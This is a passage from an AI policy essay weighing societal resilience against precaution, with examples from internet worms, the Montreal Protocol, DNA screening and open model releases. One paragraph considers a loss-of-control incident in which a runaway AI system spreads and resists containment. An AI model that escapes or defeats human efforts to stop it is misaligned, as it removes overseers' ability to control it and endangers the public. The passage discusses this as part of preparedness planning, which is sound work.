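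The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Its examples include checks on synthetic DNA orders, to make it harder to buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus, and plans for responding to cyberattacks. It describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested, which is consistent with the complaint of neglect.

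Resilience gets too little money, for understandable reasons. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) explains that its benefits are spread so widely that no single organisation gains enough to pay for it. It also needs many agencies to work together over years. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that this makes restrictions on AI companies more tempting, since a president can impose some of them alone and the burden falls on the firms that create the risk.

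Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is the internet. When worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, did billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their software and repaired it faster. Governments didn't ration computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that attackers had the advantage for a time. The internet recovered because the damage was limited, so the example is better evidence about hacking with AI than about an AI system that nobody can stop.

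Resilience may still help with loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected such incidents because they assume nobody could manage them. To contain a runaway system, a government might have to shut down networks that hospitals and water companies rely on. If the shutdown would be a disaster, officials will hesitate while the system spreads. A country that can go a week without those networks can act sooner, and so may survive a failure it otherwise wouldn't. But this preparation is useless against a system that has already defeated every means of stopping it, so it can't replace prevention.

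### Policies that do both

Governments have combined precaution with learning before. In 1987 they agreed to cut CFC production under the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. They tightened the limits several times as the evidence improved. The first cuts were modest and could have been relaxed if the warnings had proved wrong, but nobody could have quickly removed the gases already in the air.

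Several AI policies have the same structure. A developer can give a powerful hacking model to selected defenders first, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced abilities, so that they can fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Laws on reporting incidents require action in advance, but they produce information about failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends managing today's harms partly to gain practice before greater ones appear. Screening DNA orders protects people from terrorists whether or not they use AI, so it is worth doing even if the worst warnings about AI are wrong.

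The two approaches conflict over open models, which anyone can download. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour them because they spread defensive tools and reduce dependence on a few companies. They concede that open models might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and want governments to be ready to change course. But an open release can't be undone, while a company can still release a model it has withheld. That is a reason to wait when it is unclear which choice is more dangerous.

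Delaying a model's release also carries risk. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but warns against slowing down defenders while attackers get stronger. A short delay would avoid most of that risk if defenders already had the model, but a long one would not, because other developers would probably release something similar in the meantime.
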